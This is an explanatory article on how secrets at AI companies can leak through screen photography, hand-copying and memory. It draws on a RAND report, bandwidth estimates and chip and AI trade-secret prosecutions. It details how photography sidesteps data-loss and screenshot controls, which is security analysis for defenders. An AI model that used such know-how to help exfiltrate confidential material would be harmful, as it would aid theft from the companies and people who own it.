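# The analog hole at AI developers: screen photography, memorization and on-screen watermarks

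## What the analog hole is and what AI developers protect

The analog hole is the point at which protected digital information becomes visible or audible to a person, who can then record it outside digital controls. Films and documents have to be displayed before anyone can watch or read them, so someone can use a camcorder to record a copy-protected film from a television, or a phone to photograph a confidential document on a monitor. This matters particularly to AI developers because some of their most valuable secrets fit on one screen.

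The phrase "analog hole" was in use by 2002, when Hollywood was fighting the copying of digital films, though it is unclear who coined it. Publishers had adopted digital rights management, software that restricts how a buyer can use or copy a file. The restriction ended once the player turned the file into picture and sound, so a recorder at that output could make an unrestricted digital copy. In April 2002 the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the studios' trade body, sent the Senate Judiciary Committee a plan built on watermarks, signals hidden in the film itself. Slashdot's *MPAA to Senate* quoted the part that alarmed engineers, a requirement for watermark detectors in "all devices that perform analog to digital conversions". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, attacked the plan in *Hollywood Wants to Plug the "Analog Hole"* as an attempt to lock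 away general-purpose technology. In a June update, MPAA (2002) listed plugging the analog hole as its second goal, and in November MPAA's *Content Protection Status Report III* (2002) reported a setback to "a promising solution".

Congress took up the matter in 2005. The House Judiciary Committee's *Content Protection in the Digital Age* (2006) records a hearing that November on draft legislation, and a Senate committee held its own hearing in the same Congress. The bill, the Digital Transition Content Security Act, never became law. The writer Walt Crawford described it at the time as an attempt to close "the second half of the hole". The first half is the conversion of data into something a person can perceive, which is unavoidable if people are to use the data. The second is the recapture. Hollywood tried to stop recapture by regulating every recorder on sale. An employer has no say in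 how phones are built, but it has some say in which phones come into the room. In Broadcasting & Cable's *Squaring Off On 'Analog Hole'*, James Burger, an attorney for Silicon Valley companies, asked whether there were ways to put "speed bumps in the road". Most of what an employer can do about cameras would likewise slow copying without preventing it.

Unlike a camcorder copy of a film, which is worse than the original, a legible photograph of a formula is as good as the formula. Character-recognition software can turn a photographed page back into editable text. A reader can also copy a formula by hand or remember it, which nobody can do with a film.

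### One page, from storage to screen

Suppose a researcher at an AI company opens a page of internal notes on a new training method. Several controls apply to the page before she reads it.

1. The page sits on a company server in encrypted form. A thief who takes the disk without the key gets nothing readable.
2. The researcher signs in and requests the page. Access control checks who she is, what her role and project are, and perhaps which device she is using and where. She needs the page for her work, so the system grants the request.
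3. The server sends the page over an encrypted connection, which defeats anyone listening on the network.
4. Her laptop decrypts the page and holds readable text in memory. If she now tries to send the text somewhere, data loss prevention (DLP) comes into play. This is software that inspects files, messages and transfers for sensitive content and blocks or reports them. Egress control works alongside it as a technical limit on what data may leave a device or network, and how fast: a disabled USB port, a blocked upload site, a cap on the volume of outgoing traffic.
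5. The graphics hardware turns the text into an image and passes it to the monitor. The video link may carry encryption too, under a scheme called HDCP that Intel developed to stop the copying of films. The monitor has to undo that encryption in order to show the picture.
6. Light leaves the screen.

Every control in steps 1 to 5 acts on a file, a request, a message or a video signal, all of which are inside a computer or on a wire. The light from the screen carries no sensitivity label for software to check and crosses no gateway where a rule could stop it. The controls still worked as intended, because they delivered the page only to an authorized reader.

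More powerful software does not change this. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, describes a demanding form of DLP in which the core of the operating system tags every copy, export or intermediate file that derives from a sensitive one, and refuses to write tagged data to an unapproved destination. A photograph of the screen also derives from the sensitive file, but the phone creates it under a different operating system, so the photograph is never tagged.

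Unlike a phone photo of the screen, a screenshot requires a program to request the display's contents from the operating system, which can block the request, return a black rectangle, or record the user and the time. RAND's benchmarks accordingly include policies that limit or block screen capture on machines used for sensitive work, with monitoring of any approved exceptions. A phone camera doesn't go through the laptop's operating system, so the laptop's logs may show when the researcher had a page open, but not that someone photographed it. Blocking screenshots doesn't prevent photography, but it is still worthwhile because software can take thousands of perfect screenshots, while a photographer has to bring up each page and aim.

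### Weights and insights

AI developers have two main kinds of secret to protect. The first is model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. For instance, a server running DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, loads files that hold hundreds of billions of these numbers. DeepSeek published them, while most leading American developers keep theirs secret. No single number means anything to a reader, but anyone with the complete set can run the model immediately and adapt it to new uses.

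An algorithmic insight is a technique, method or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems. RAND's definition covers ways of training a model, improving it after the main training run, and running it more cheaply or getting better answers out of it. It excludes weights, raw datasets and public knowledge. One of the report's historical examples is the 2022 "Chinchilla" finding from the AI company DeepMind. Developers had been building models that were too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and a smaller model trained on more text did better for the same computing budget. The core of the idea can be stated in one sentence. DeepMind published the result, but a company that had kept it secret would have had an advantage on every large training run.

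Some insights are far bulkier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention complete training pipelines that take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, which are hard to steal just by looking at a screen. They do not find a strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is conceptually compact, and participants in RAND's workshop thought that an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The same insight may also exist in code, in a design document and in its developers' heads, and each form is open to a different kind of theft.

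Stealing a weight file gives a thief one working model, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief goes on to train, provided the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between its answers. An adversary who had obtained this method before publication would have had no model to deploy but could have made each later model much more useful. The report measures the general value of such ideas by the computation they save. Between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic progress halved the computation needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months.

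For the analog hole, though, the important difference between weights and insights is whether people have to look at them. Nobody needs to read weights, so RAND's earlier report on the subject, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, could recommend that companies keep them only on servers, and never on laptops, from the second of its five security levels up. The size of weight files is a further barrier. An insight is useless to a research team until its members have read or heard it, so it has to pass through screens and conversations in ordinary work.

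### RAND's map of the ways insights leak

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published on 20 July 2026, extends the earlier report's framework from weights to insights. It is the most systematic public treatment of the problem, and it rests largely on the judgement of 20 experts. Ten met for a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed remotely. The team also held eight 45-minute interviews, scanned the literature and collected comments on a draft. Security specialists dominated the panel. Four participants listed security engineering, four listed security leadership and three listed human intelligence attacks, while one listed AI research and one listed AI safety.

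The result is a catalogue of 44 attack vectors, meaning individual techniques that an adversary might combine, in nine categories that run from software exploits and stolen credentials to supply chains and physical break-ins. Thirty-eight carry over from the weights report. Of the six new ones, three concern surveillance and direct observation:

- External surveillance covers photography through a window, drones and long-range microphones.
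- Internal surveillance means a hidden camera or microphone in the rooms where people discuss insights.
- Shoulder surfing is the direct, in-person viewing of a screen or workspace.

Older entries also become more important. An intruder who gains control of a meeting-room camera, or of the monitor itself, can watch the work without stealing a file, and a glass wall or whiteboard can reflect a display that is out of direct view. According to the report, this is because visual surveillance was at most one step in a much longer operation to steal weights, but seeing a screen may be enough to steal a short insight.

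Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite 2016 experiments on shoulder surfing at 46 companies in eight countries. Hired testers captured sensitive information by sight in 91 percent of attempts, and 49 percent of attempts took less than 15 minutes. These figures are a decade old and describe companies in general, so they are better evidence of how careless offices can be than of practices at the leading AI laboratories.

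The catalogue's 44 vectors do not include the case that concerns an employer most, an authorized employee who photographs her own screen. A footnote mentions a distinct category for insider threats, but none of the nine categories has that name. The nearest entries are bribery and cooperation, former employees, and the removal of devices. The case was considered, since photographs appear in a list of things that a search at the exit should catch, and the catalogue comes with a warning that it is not exhaustive. Still, a security team that worked through the table line by line could miss it.

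Participants rated human intelligence threats (recruiting people, pressuring them or drawing them out in conversation) and other weaknesses in personnel and process as highly feasible for adversaries at every level of capability, including amateurs. The examples include former employees, social engineering (tricking staff into helping an attacker) and lapses that don't involve optical capture, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. The experts gave yes-or-no judgements, which the team aggregated and converted to a scale of 1 to 5, so a high score seems to mean that many of them thought an attack possible. It doesn't estimate how often the attack happens. Outsiders also can't check how shoulder surfing scored against bribery, because chapter 4 refers readers to Appendix D for the full scores and Appendix D contains none.

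The team used the catalogue to build five insight security levels (ISLs), each a set of measures matched to a class of adversary. The levels are cumulative, so a company at ISL3 has also implemented the measures in ISL1 and ISL2.

| Level | Adversary | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
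| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but real access |
| ISL4 | Leading state agencies, standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| ISL5 | The most capable states, top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels describe what a company would probably need to protect a given insight from a given adversary. The authors leave companies to decide which insights deserve the effort, and they ask readers not to treat the benchmarks as a compliance checklist. The team's method did not include testing any level against a real or simulated attack. The experts largely agreed on the contents of ISL1 and ISL2 but disagreed about whether the more burdensome measures at higher levels were worth the disruption to research.

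What matters most for screen photography is that ISL3 is the level designed to stop insiders. It includes DLP and a block on screenshots, and it bars personal devices from the networks used for sensitive research. But only ISL4 bans carrying those devices into secure research areas, so a company could meet ISL3 while every insider still brought a phone camera into them.

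## How much information fits through a photograph, a notebook or a memory

An employee can carry information past a company's digital controls with a camera, a pen or her memory. How much she can take depends on how long she has and how fast she can copy:

time = size ÷ rate

Rough assumptions about the rate are enough, because an AI company's secrets differ in size by a factor of several hundred million. Suppose a full screen shows 5,000 characters of prose or 50 lines of code, and a person needs five seconds to bring up a screen and photograph it.

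A write-up of a new training method might run to 3,000 characters, or about 500 words. It fits on one screen, so someone can copy it in five seconds with one photograph.

In March 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accidentally published the source code of its programming tool Claude Code through a packaging error. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, the leak exposed around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, but no model weights. Photographing a codebase of this realistic size would take 10,000 screens, or about 14 hours at five seconds per screen.

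One terabyte of model weights holds roughly 500 billion weights at two bytes each. Hexadecimal notation uses two characters per byte, so writing the weights out takes 2 trillion characters, or 400 million screens. Photographing them at five seconds each would take 63 years without a break, and someone ten times faster would still need six. If one character in a million came out wrong, the copy would contain two million errors, and nothing in the text would show where they were.

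However, a display can transmit machine-readable data much faster than text, so model weights are safe from cameras only if they never reach an employee's screen.

Theft of the codebase is harder to rule out because photographing all of it would take only 14 hours, though an employee who opened 1,900 files in turn would leave a conspicuous trail in the access logs. A thief may not need all of it. The average file in the Claude Code leak had about 260 lines, which fill six screens, and an engineer who already knew which file mattered could photograph that many in half a minute.

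AI tools weaken the protection that a secret's size gives it. A language model can condense a large body of code, notes and test results into a summary that fits on one screen, and producing such summaries is a normal use of the assistants that AI companies give their staff. The summary won't run as a program, but a competitor may only want to know how the program works. According to Nolan, the main commercial risk of the Claude Code leak is that rivals could work out how the software around the model operates and improve their own products. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that an internal assistant with broad access to a company's code might show users material they aren't authorized to see. A summary could then reveal the contents of files to someone who could not have opened them.

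### Copying by hand and from memory

The handwriting estimates assume a speed of two characters a second, or 24 words a minute. At that speed, copying the 3,000-character insight in full takes 25 minutes. Most lines of code are much shorter than the screen is wide, which makes them faster to copy by hand but not to photograph. At an average of 40 characters a line, the codebase has 20 million characters, and copying it takes about 2,800 hours, or 16 months of full-time work. Copying the terabyte of weights takes 32,000 years.

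The speed of memorization is harder to estimate, but *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) provides a figure that can serve as a ceiling. The paper reviews measurements of human performance from most of a century and concludes that people process information at about 10 bits per second, whatever they are doing. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) The senses take in roughly a billion bits per second.

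Their simplest derivation uses a typist copying a manuscript. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second at five characters a word. A reader of English can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about one bit on average, and the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. If she has to copy random characters, she slows down sharply because she can no longer guess what comes next. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article on brain-computer interfaces, explains that the rate counts which key she hits but not how hard she hits it, because only the choice of key changes the text.

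The most direct evidence on memorizing comes from memory competitions. In one event, contestants study pages of binary digits for five minutes and have 15 minutes to write them down. The record holder recalled 1,467 digits correctly, or about 5 bits per second of study. In another event, contestants memorize the order of a shuffled deck of cards and start to recall it five minutes after first seeing it. The 2018 record holder memorized the deck in 12.74 seconds. A deck has about 2^226 possible orders, so he took in about 18 bits per second.

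At 10 bits per second and one bit per character, the 3,000-character insight takes five minutes to absorb. The codebase takes about 560 hours, if code is as predictable as English. A human reader can't predict weights the way they can predict text, so the terabyte of weights remains 8 trillion bits and takes 25,000 years.

| Method and assumed rate | Insight (3,000 characters) | Codebase (500,000 lines) | Weights (1 terabyte) |
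|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, one screen every 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 14 hours | 63 years |
| Handwriting, 2 characters a second | 25 minutes | 2,800 hours | 32,000 years |
| Memory, ceiling of 10 bits a second | 5 minutes | 560 hours | 25,000 years |

Memory looks faster than handwriting in this table only because the 10-bit figure measures how quickly people take in information, not how much they keep. When the journal *Neuron* published the paper in January 2025, Scientific American reported that people "remember" at about 10 bits per second, which readers could easily mistake for a rate of permanent storage. The card champion had to hold his 226 bits for only a few minutes, and nobody could read code for 560 hours and then write it all out.

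The estimate of 10 bits per second may also be too low as a measure of intake, since Zheng and Meister's table puts reading at 28 to 45 bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews the dispute over the estimate and cites an objection by the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski that the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. That objection matters little here, because memorizing a document is deliberate. Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). The reading rate matters more, but a person who reads at 40 bits per second still forgets most of the wording. For exact recall, 10 bits per second is too high an estimate for anyone but a memory champion.

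Zheng and Meister consider the evidence for photographic memory weak. People who could glance at a page and later read it back from a mental image would win every memory contest, but contest results show no sign of this ability. One old experiment reported a woman who could retain an image of 10,000 random dots from one day to another, which would require about 100 bits per second, but no supporting studies have appeared since. A security team doesn't need to know whether photographic memory exists, because memorizing the terabyte at 100 bits per second would still take 2,500 years, and a person with an ordinary memory could already remember the insight.

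Zheng and Meister also calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. That is less than 1/250 of the terabyte.

The five and 25 minutes in the table are probably overestimates for an insight, because they assume that the employee wants every character. A researcher who understands the method can write down one formula and two settings and leave out the rest. An expert can also predict more of the page than an outsider can, so she has less to remember.

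### What a few lines can be worth

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that there are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He added that he was sure people were trying to steal such secrets and that they might be succeeding.

Amodei gave no example, and he had a reason to pick a striking number because he was asking the US government for help against industrial espionage. But the number isn't absurd. He said at the same event that the industry was getting to models that cost $1 billion or even $10 billion to train. A change that cut the cost of a $1 billion training run by 10 percent would save $100 million on its first use, and many changes to a training method take only a few lines to write.

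The pace of algorithmic progress gives another way to value an insight. The eight-month halving that RAND reports is equivalent to a gain of 2^(12/8), or roughly threefold, each year. Economists of AI call this a gain in effective compute, since it has the same effect as owning three times as many chips. Over the same period, developers increased the actual computation in their largest training runs about fivefold a year, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues multiply the two to get growth of more than tenfold. The data behind RAND's figure end in 2023, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Amodei's newer, looser estimate was that the cost of producing a given level of model intelligence was falling about fourfold a year. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they show no sign of a slowdown after 2023.

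At the threefold rate, a method that halves the computation a developer needs is worth eight months of the field's average progress, and one that saves 10 percent is worth about five weeks. These leads sound modest, but a company with dozens of such secrets might be years ahead of a rival with none. An employee who leaks steadily could therefore do far more damage than any one photograph would suggest.

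### Separate security levels for weights and insights

The differences in size and rate explain why RAND and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, give weights and insights separate security levels.

RAND's weights report examines the protection needed in each of the five settings where a company handles weight files, including training, research and public deployment. That method doesn't work for insights because they turn up in too many places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead start from the properties of insights and the ways an adversary might obtain them in any setting. They regard complete isolation of insights as extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. A company can also aim for different security levels for its weights and its insights. If it thinks adversaries are more likely to go after the weights, it might protect them at level 4, against leading state agencies,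 and its insights only at level 2. Protecting insights still requires a suitable level of weight security, partly because someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the methods used to make it.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, had already split RAND's original levels in a similar way, into levels for weights and levels for secrets, and given each a numerical threshold. A company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching adversary from stealing its best model in under two months. It reaches a level for secrets if it has a 95 percent chance of leaking no more than 1 kilobyte of the most important 10 kilobytes of information from the past month.

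One kilobyte is 1,000 characters of plain text, or a fifth of a screen under the assumptions above. The full 10 kilobytes fit on two screens. A single photograph of the right page would therefore capture five times Dean's threshold. This would be true at all five levels, because the permitted leak is the same at each and only the adversary changes.

Dean writes that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, and gives the amounts as 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes a month. Those amounts differ by a factor of two billion, so his argument is stronger than he makes it sound. Moving 2 terabytes in a month means sending about 0.8 megabytes every second. A company can limit outgoing traffic enough to prevent that, but a limit low enough to block 1 kilobyte would also stop its staff from sending email.

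The forecast also estimates how many people could leak a secret. Dean assumes that around 1,000 employees at the leading American company have relatively broad access to algorithmic insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. He expects that number to rise to about 2,000 through 2026. He assumes that 0.5 percent of them are passing information to the other side, roughly the rate of spies among the top 1,000 people on the Manhattan Project, and that this share peaks at 1 percent in 2026. That would mean between five and 20 people. He thinks an amateur might get important insights by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000.

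These numbers are assumptions in a scenario, and anonymous polls at security workshops informed only some of them. No company could identify the ten most useful kilobytes in a month of research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Dean's forecast as an example of a quantitative approach but choose not to follow it. Still, the threshold specifies how little has to leak before the protection has failed, which RAND's descriptions of its levels leave vague.

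### How much a thief really gains

So far this has assumed that a stolen insight is worth having. There is a serious case that it often isn't.

One reason is that rivals may find the same thing themselves, as happened with reasoning models. Amodei said in March 2025 that these had come from OpenAI first, within the previous six months. DeepSeek had published a paper on its own reasoning model that January, and Anthropic had announced a version in February. Anyone who used OpenAI's product could see that such models were possible, and competent teams then worked out how to build them. Amodei also described DeepSeek as the first Chinese company to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as the leading American ones. If a rival would work out a method within six months anyway, stealing a photograph of it saves the rival at most six months.

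This argument works best for insights that outsiders can observe. RAND's report contrasts reasoning models, which competitors easily notice and copy, with a subtle training trick that leaves no obvious trace in the finished product. A rival that doesn't know the trick exists can't try to reproduce it. According to the report, some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might remain uniquely valuable for years. The report doesn't estimate how many fall into each group, and anyone outside the companies would struggle to find out.

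An old insight can stay valuable even in a field that triples its efficiency every year, because much of that progress consists of adding new methods to old ones. Suppose a company discovers a way to clean its training data that saves 20 percent of the computation, and later discovers a better architecture. If the two savings combine, the cleaning method still saves 20 percent for anyone who learns it, but it becomes worthless if the new architecture makes the cleaning unnecessary.

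The gain also depends on the thief's own computing power, because a stolen insight can only multiply what the thief already has. If a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips steals a method that doubles efficiency, it can do what the leader could have done with a fifth of its chips before adopting the method. Amodei made a similar point in defence of export controls on chips, arguing that a developer with more chips still gets a better model however far algorithms improve. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported spending on DeepSeek-V3, sometimes cited as a counterexample, covered only the computation for the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

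Only large competitors and states have the computing power to exploit a major training insight, and they are the adversaries AI companies worry about most. A thief without chips might also sell the insight to someone who has them. Some insights need little computing power. RAND's report points to techniques for adjusting a finished model, or for building software around it, which small teams could apply to models that anyone can download.

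A page that describes a method usually omits failed attempts and unwritten practical details, so a stranger may not be able to make the method work. Xie and Alanwar describe the same defect in research papers. They report that on PaperBench, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce published AI research, the success rate was 57.4 percent with conventional papers and 64.4 percent with a fuller package that included the abandoned lines of work and the raw evidence. The missing material helped, but the agents achieved most of that success rate without it. An internal note is likely to explain less than a paper, which scientists write for strangers. A thief with only the final answer still avoids the search, because he knows which of many plausible ideas worked and can focus his own experiments on it.

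Using stolen weights takes none of this skill, since the model already works. The decisive theft in Dean's scenario, in early 2027, is of a weight file, even though he expects secrets to be much easier to steal. But a particular model loses value as better ones appear. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei said, a rival could train an equivalent a year later for a quarter of the price.

RAND's team does not try to quantify the damage from any particular theft, and Amodei's $100 million figure remains an assertion. Most of what appears on a researcher's screen would probably be worth little to a competitor, and a small share would probably be worth a great deal to the few competitors able to use it. Both kinds can take up the same number of lines, so a company can't tell them apart by length. It also can't rely on a thief to choose badly, because an employee who works on a method is well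 placed to know whether it matters.

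## Documented cases of photographed and hand-copied secrets

Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan say employees have used cameras to copy secrets from their screens. The best-documented cases concern chip design and manufacturing. None involves an algorithmic insight from an AI laboratory, and it is unclear whether such a case has ever become public. The chip cases are still a useful guide because the secrets were documents that engineers had to read to do their jobs.

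### The Ghandali and Khosravi indictment

On 18 February 2026, a federal grand jury in San Jose, California, charged Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali with stealing, attempting to steal and conspiring to steal trade secrets, and with obstruction. The allegations come from the *Indictment* (2026) and a press release, *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, both from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Both documents give only the prosecution's account.

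All three lived together and worked on processors. Samaneh Ghandali was a security engineer for the chips in Google's Pixel phones, and Soroor Ghandali interned at Google in the spring of 2022. Khosravi worked for the maker of the Snapdragon phone processors, which prosecutors call Company 2.

The alleged scheme began with file transfers. Prosecutors say that Samaneh Ghandali uploaded more than 300 Google files to a messaging service between August 2021 and July 2023, and that her sister Soroor uploaded more than 35. Some of the files allegedly reached Khosravi's work laptop at Company 2 and Soroor's laptop at her next employer.

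Google's security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's uploads in July 2023, almost two years after the first of them. An investigator interviewed her on 27 July, and Google cut off her access. On 18 August she signed an affidavit stating that she had shared nothing with outsiders and had searched her devices and accounts, including photo storage, for Google material. Her sister had signed a similar statement the year before, after Google's systems detected the sister downloading files to a USB drive. Prosecutors allege that the defendants submitted false affidavits. Google told CNBC that routine monitoring had uncovered the theft and that the company had then alerted law enforcement, according to Antena 3's *Trei ingineri din Silicon Valley sunt acuzați de furtul secretelor comerciale*.

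The photography of Company 2's material allegedly began on 23 August, five days after the affidavit, and continued until March 2024. According to the indictment, Samaneh Ghandali's iPhone was used to take about 20 photographs of Khosravi's work screens in the first two days. It was used to take about 24 more on 6 December, between roughly 10:30 and 11:15 p.m., some of which showed trade secrets about the Snapdragon chips' security design. The couple left for Iran the next day. On 16 December, while they were there, someone opened at least 19 of the photographs on her MacBook. The indictment identifies the phone, and the press release names her as the photographer. A watermark on the screen would have identified Khosravi's account but not who took the photographs.

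Those times are rare evidence of how fast people photograph documents in practice. Twenty-four photographs in 45 minutes is one every 112 seconds, far slower than the one every five seconds assumed earlier. The photographer may have been choosing pages or may have stopped for a while. At this pace, photographing a codebase of 10,000 screens would take 312 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work, instead of 14 hours. Photographing an insight that fits on one page would still take less than two minutes.

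The FBI searched the family's home on 26 March 2024 and found more than 800 photographs of computer screens on one laptop. The photographs showed Google or Company 2 material, but the indictment doesn't give separate totals for the two companies. Only one of the twelve theft counts appears to rest on photographs. The others concern uploads, downloads and files on the wrong laptops.

Prosecutors describe the photography as a way to avoid detection. The timing fits, since the photographs of Company 2's screens began within a month of Google's interview. But the screens belonged to a different company, so this is not a clear example of a thief switching from uploads to a camera because of DLP. Khosravi also allegedly kept downloading Company 2's confidential files during the trip to Iran, so photography had not fully replaced digital copying.

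Each trade secret count carries up to 10 years in prison, and the obstruction count carries up to 20. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California listed the next hearing for 20 February 2026, when the defendants were to identify their lawyers. There seem to be no press reports of a plea, trial or dismissal since then. The three defendants are presumed innocent unless convicted.

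### Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea

On 27 April 2026, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court convicted several people over the theft of trade secrets from TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. The secrets concerned its 2-nanometre process, which had entered volume production months earlier.

The central figure was Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer who had moved to the marketing division of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, the local arm of a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with manufacturing equipment. From the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, Chen repeatedly asked two engineers still at TSMC for confidential technical information. Prosecutors say the information included trade secrets about the equipment that etches circuits into 2-nanometre chips, the Taipei Times reported. According to prosecutors, it was photographed and reproduced so that Tokyo Electron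 could test and improve its own machines and win more of TSMC's orders.

TSMC discovered the leak itself after noticing irregularities. The newspaper's reports don't explain what these were, so they might have been unusual entries in an access log or something a colleague noticed. TSMC investigated internally and complained to the authorities on 8 July 2025, and investigators carried out searches and interrogations between 25 and 28 July. By then, Chen's requests had continued for as long as two years.

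| Defendant | Role | Prosecutors sought | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Former TSMC engineer, then at Tokyo Electron Taiwan | 14 years | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC employee | Not reported | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC engineer | 9 years | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC engineer | 7 years | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee, accused of destroying evidence | Not reported | 10 months, suspended, and NT$1 million |

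The court also fined Tokyo Electron Taiwan NT$150 million (about US$4.8 million). The Taipei Times reported that the court suspended the fine for three years, with NT$100 million to go to TSMC as compensation and NT$50 million to the treasury. This was the first case against a company under Taiwan's National Security Act. Prosecutors argued that the firm had failed to supervise Chen, and investigators found TSMC secrets in the firm's cloud storage. After the first indictments, the parent company said it had no evidence that the 2-nanometre technology had reached third parties. The defendants had a right to appeal, but it is unclear whether any did.

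The recipient, Tokyo Electron, was unusually well placed to use a page of etching conditions because it builds etching machines and employs the engineers who tune them. It didn't need a complete description of the 2-nanometre process. An AI company faces a similar risk when an engineer joins a competitor or supplier and keeps in touch with former colleagues, because the people asking for a photograph then know exactly which page they want.

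Two accusations in South Korea would add to the pattern if they hold up. A former employee of SK hynix, a maker of memory chips, is accused of photographing about 11,000 pages, which would take 15 hours at five seconds a page and more than 340 hours at the pace of the December session in San Jose. A former Samsung employee is accused of copying the steps of a memory-chip process by hand for CXMT, a Chinese competitor. A manufacturing process can be written as a sequence of steps and settings short enough to fit in a notebook. Both accusations deserve less weight than the Taiwanese verdict because their details and outcomes are unconfirmed.

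### Linwei Ding's digital copies

The confirmed theft that comes closest to involving an AI laboratory's own secrets was carried out by uploading files, without a camera. Linwei Ding was a Google software engineer who worked on the systems that run AI models in its data centres. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California (*Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*), the trial evidence showed that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models, but not the training methods.

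Ding had access to this material for his job. *Indictment* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2024) alleges that he copied the contents of the source files into new documents before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Like photography, this method separated the text from its original file. But the new documents still crossed Google's network, and Google kept records of the traffic.

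Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the more than 500 files he had uploaded earlier. He resigned on 26 December, and three days later Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. Google then searched his past network activity and found the older uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier.

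Camera footage from the entrance to Ding's building also showed that a colleague had been scanning his badge while Ding was in China, so that he appeared to be at work.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, ruling that prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the trade secret convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). According to *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026), the judge found that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft.

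Twelve days later the same judge called the theft systematic and brazen, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution for its losses, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported.

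Digital copying was convenient for Ding, but he took few enough pages that he could have photographed them instead. If each of the 2,000 pages fitted on one screen, photographing them all would have taken less than three hours at five seconds each, or about 62 hours at the slower pace, and he had nearly a year. Even if every upload had been blocked, the theft would have been possible with more work.

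### How the thefts came to light

None of these accounts describes anyone noticing an employee photographing a screen. In both Google cases, the first sign of trouble was a file transfer. Ding's public pitch to investors then led Google to discover the rest of his copying. The irregularities at TSMC remain unexplained, but an internal investigation of them led to a criminal complaint.

Company 2's experience is more worrying for an employer. It had restricted access to its chip documents, logged the addresses from which employees signed in and monitored file transfers. Nothing in the indictment suggests these controls revealed the photography, which allegedly continued for seven months. The FBI found the photographs in a home where a former employee of another company lived, after that company had caught her uploading files. Agents probably would not have found the pictures of Khosravi's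 screen if the Ghandali sisters had never used a messaging service or a USB drive at Google.

Once agents had the devices, though, the photographs were good evidence. Prosecutors could place the December session within a 45-minute period, say when someone opened the images in Iran, and match photographs on a phone with copies on a laptop. A phone camera takes information out of the employer's digital systems but creates another digital file, with its own dates and copies. A handwritten page has no such record, and memorizing information leaves nothing for agents to seize.

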